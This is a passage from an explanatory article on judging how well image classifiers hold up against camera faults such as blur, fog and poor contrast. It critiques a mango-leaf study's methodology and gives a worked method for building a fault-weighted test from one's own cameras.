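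They suggest that small, specialised networks may suit real farms better, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The corrupted set seems to include the networks' training photographs, because VGG-16's clean error in the corruption comparison is only 0.6%, while its error on the held-out test photographs was 5%. The two ResNets reached only 67% and 68% accuracy on the held-out photographs, which more likely reflects a problem in their training than a fault of deep networks.

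The results for single corruptions would still matter to someone choosing between the two best networks. The scores here are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect:

| F1 score, averaged over severities | LCNN | VGG-16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Motion blur | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Defocus blur | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Saturation | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.23 | 0.56 |

LCNN looks better for a shaky phone, and VGG-16 for difficult light.

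### Building a test from one's own cameras

The best starting point is a collection of bad pictures from the cameras in question, sorted by fault, with a count of how often each fault occurs. It also helps, where possible, to photograph the same scenes with and without the fault, for example before and after cleaning a lens. Because the content stays the same, a drop in accuracy must come from the fault. The StreetView test similarly changed only the camera, the year or the country.

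The pictures should come from many cameras and days, because a thousand frames from one foggy morning contain much less information than a thousand from different mornings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, accuracy on the shifted test varied much more when the CIFAR-10 test consisted of many altered copies of a few photographs. For independent pictures, a 95% interval of ±3 points requires about 1,000 pictures at 60% accuracy and about 400 at 90%.

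Rare faults will not supply that many examples, but a tester can simulate more by adapting an existing corruption program. To set the program's strength, the tester can compare its output with the real examples, measuring, for instance, the noise on a plain grey surface or the width of a blurred edge. The next step is to run several different networks on both the real and the simulated pictures. If each network has a similar error on both sets and the networks rank in the same order, the simulation is a reasonable substitute for that fault. Applying the simulation only to photographs that no network trained on avoids the problem in the mango-leaf study.

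Finally, weight each fault by how often it occurs. If $w_c$ is the share of pictures with condition $c$ (including no fault) and $E_c$ is the error rate under it, the expected error in use is $\sum_c w_cE_c$. In this invented example, two classifiers have the same plain average error of 20% on the two faults:

| Error (%) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fault | 4 | 5 |
| Fog | 30 | 15 |
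| Motion blur | 10 | 25 |
| Site with 12% fog and 3% blur | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Site with 3% fog and 12% blur | 5.5 | 7.7 |

B is the better choice at the foggy site and A at the other. The counts should cover a full year if weather matters. Testing also requires a separate set of undamaged pictures from places the classifier has not seen, because in the StreetView test accuracy fell far more on pictures from a new country than on pictures from an old camera.
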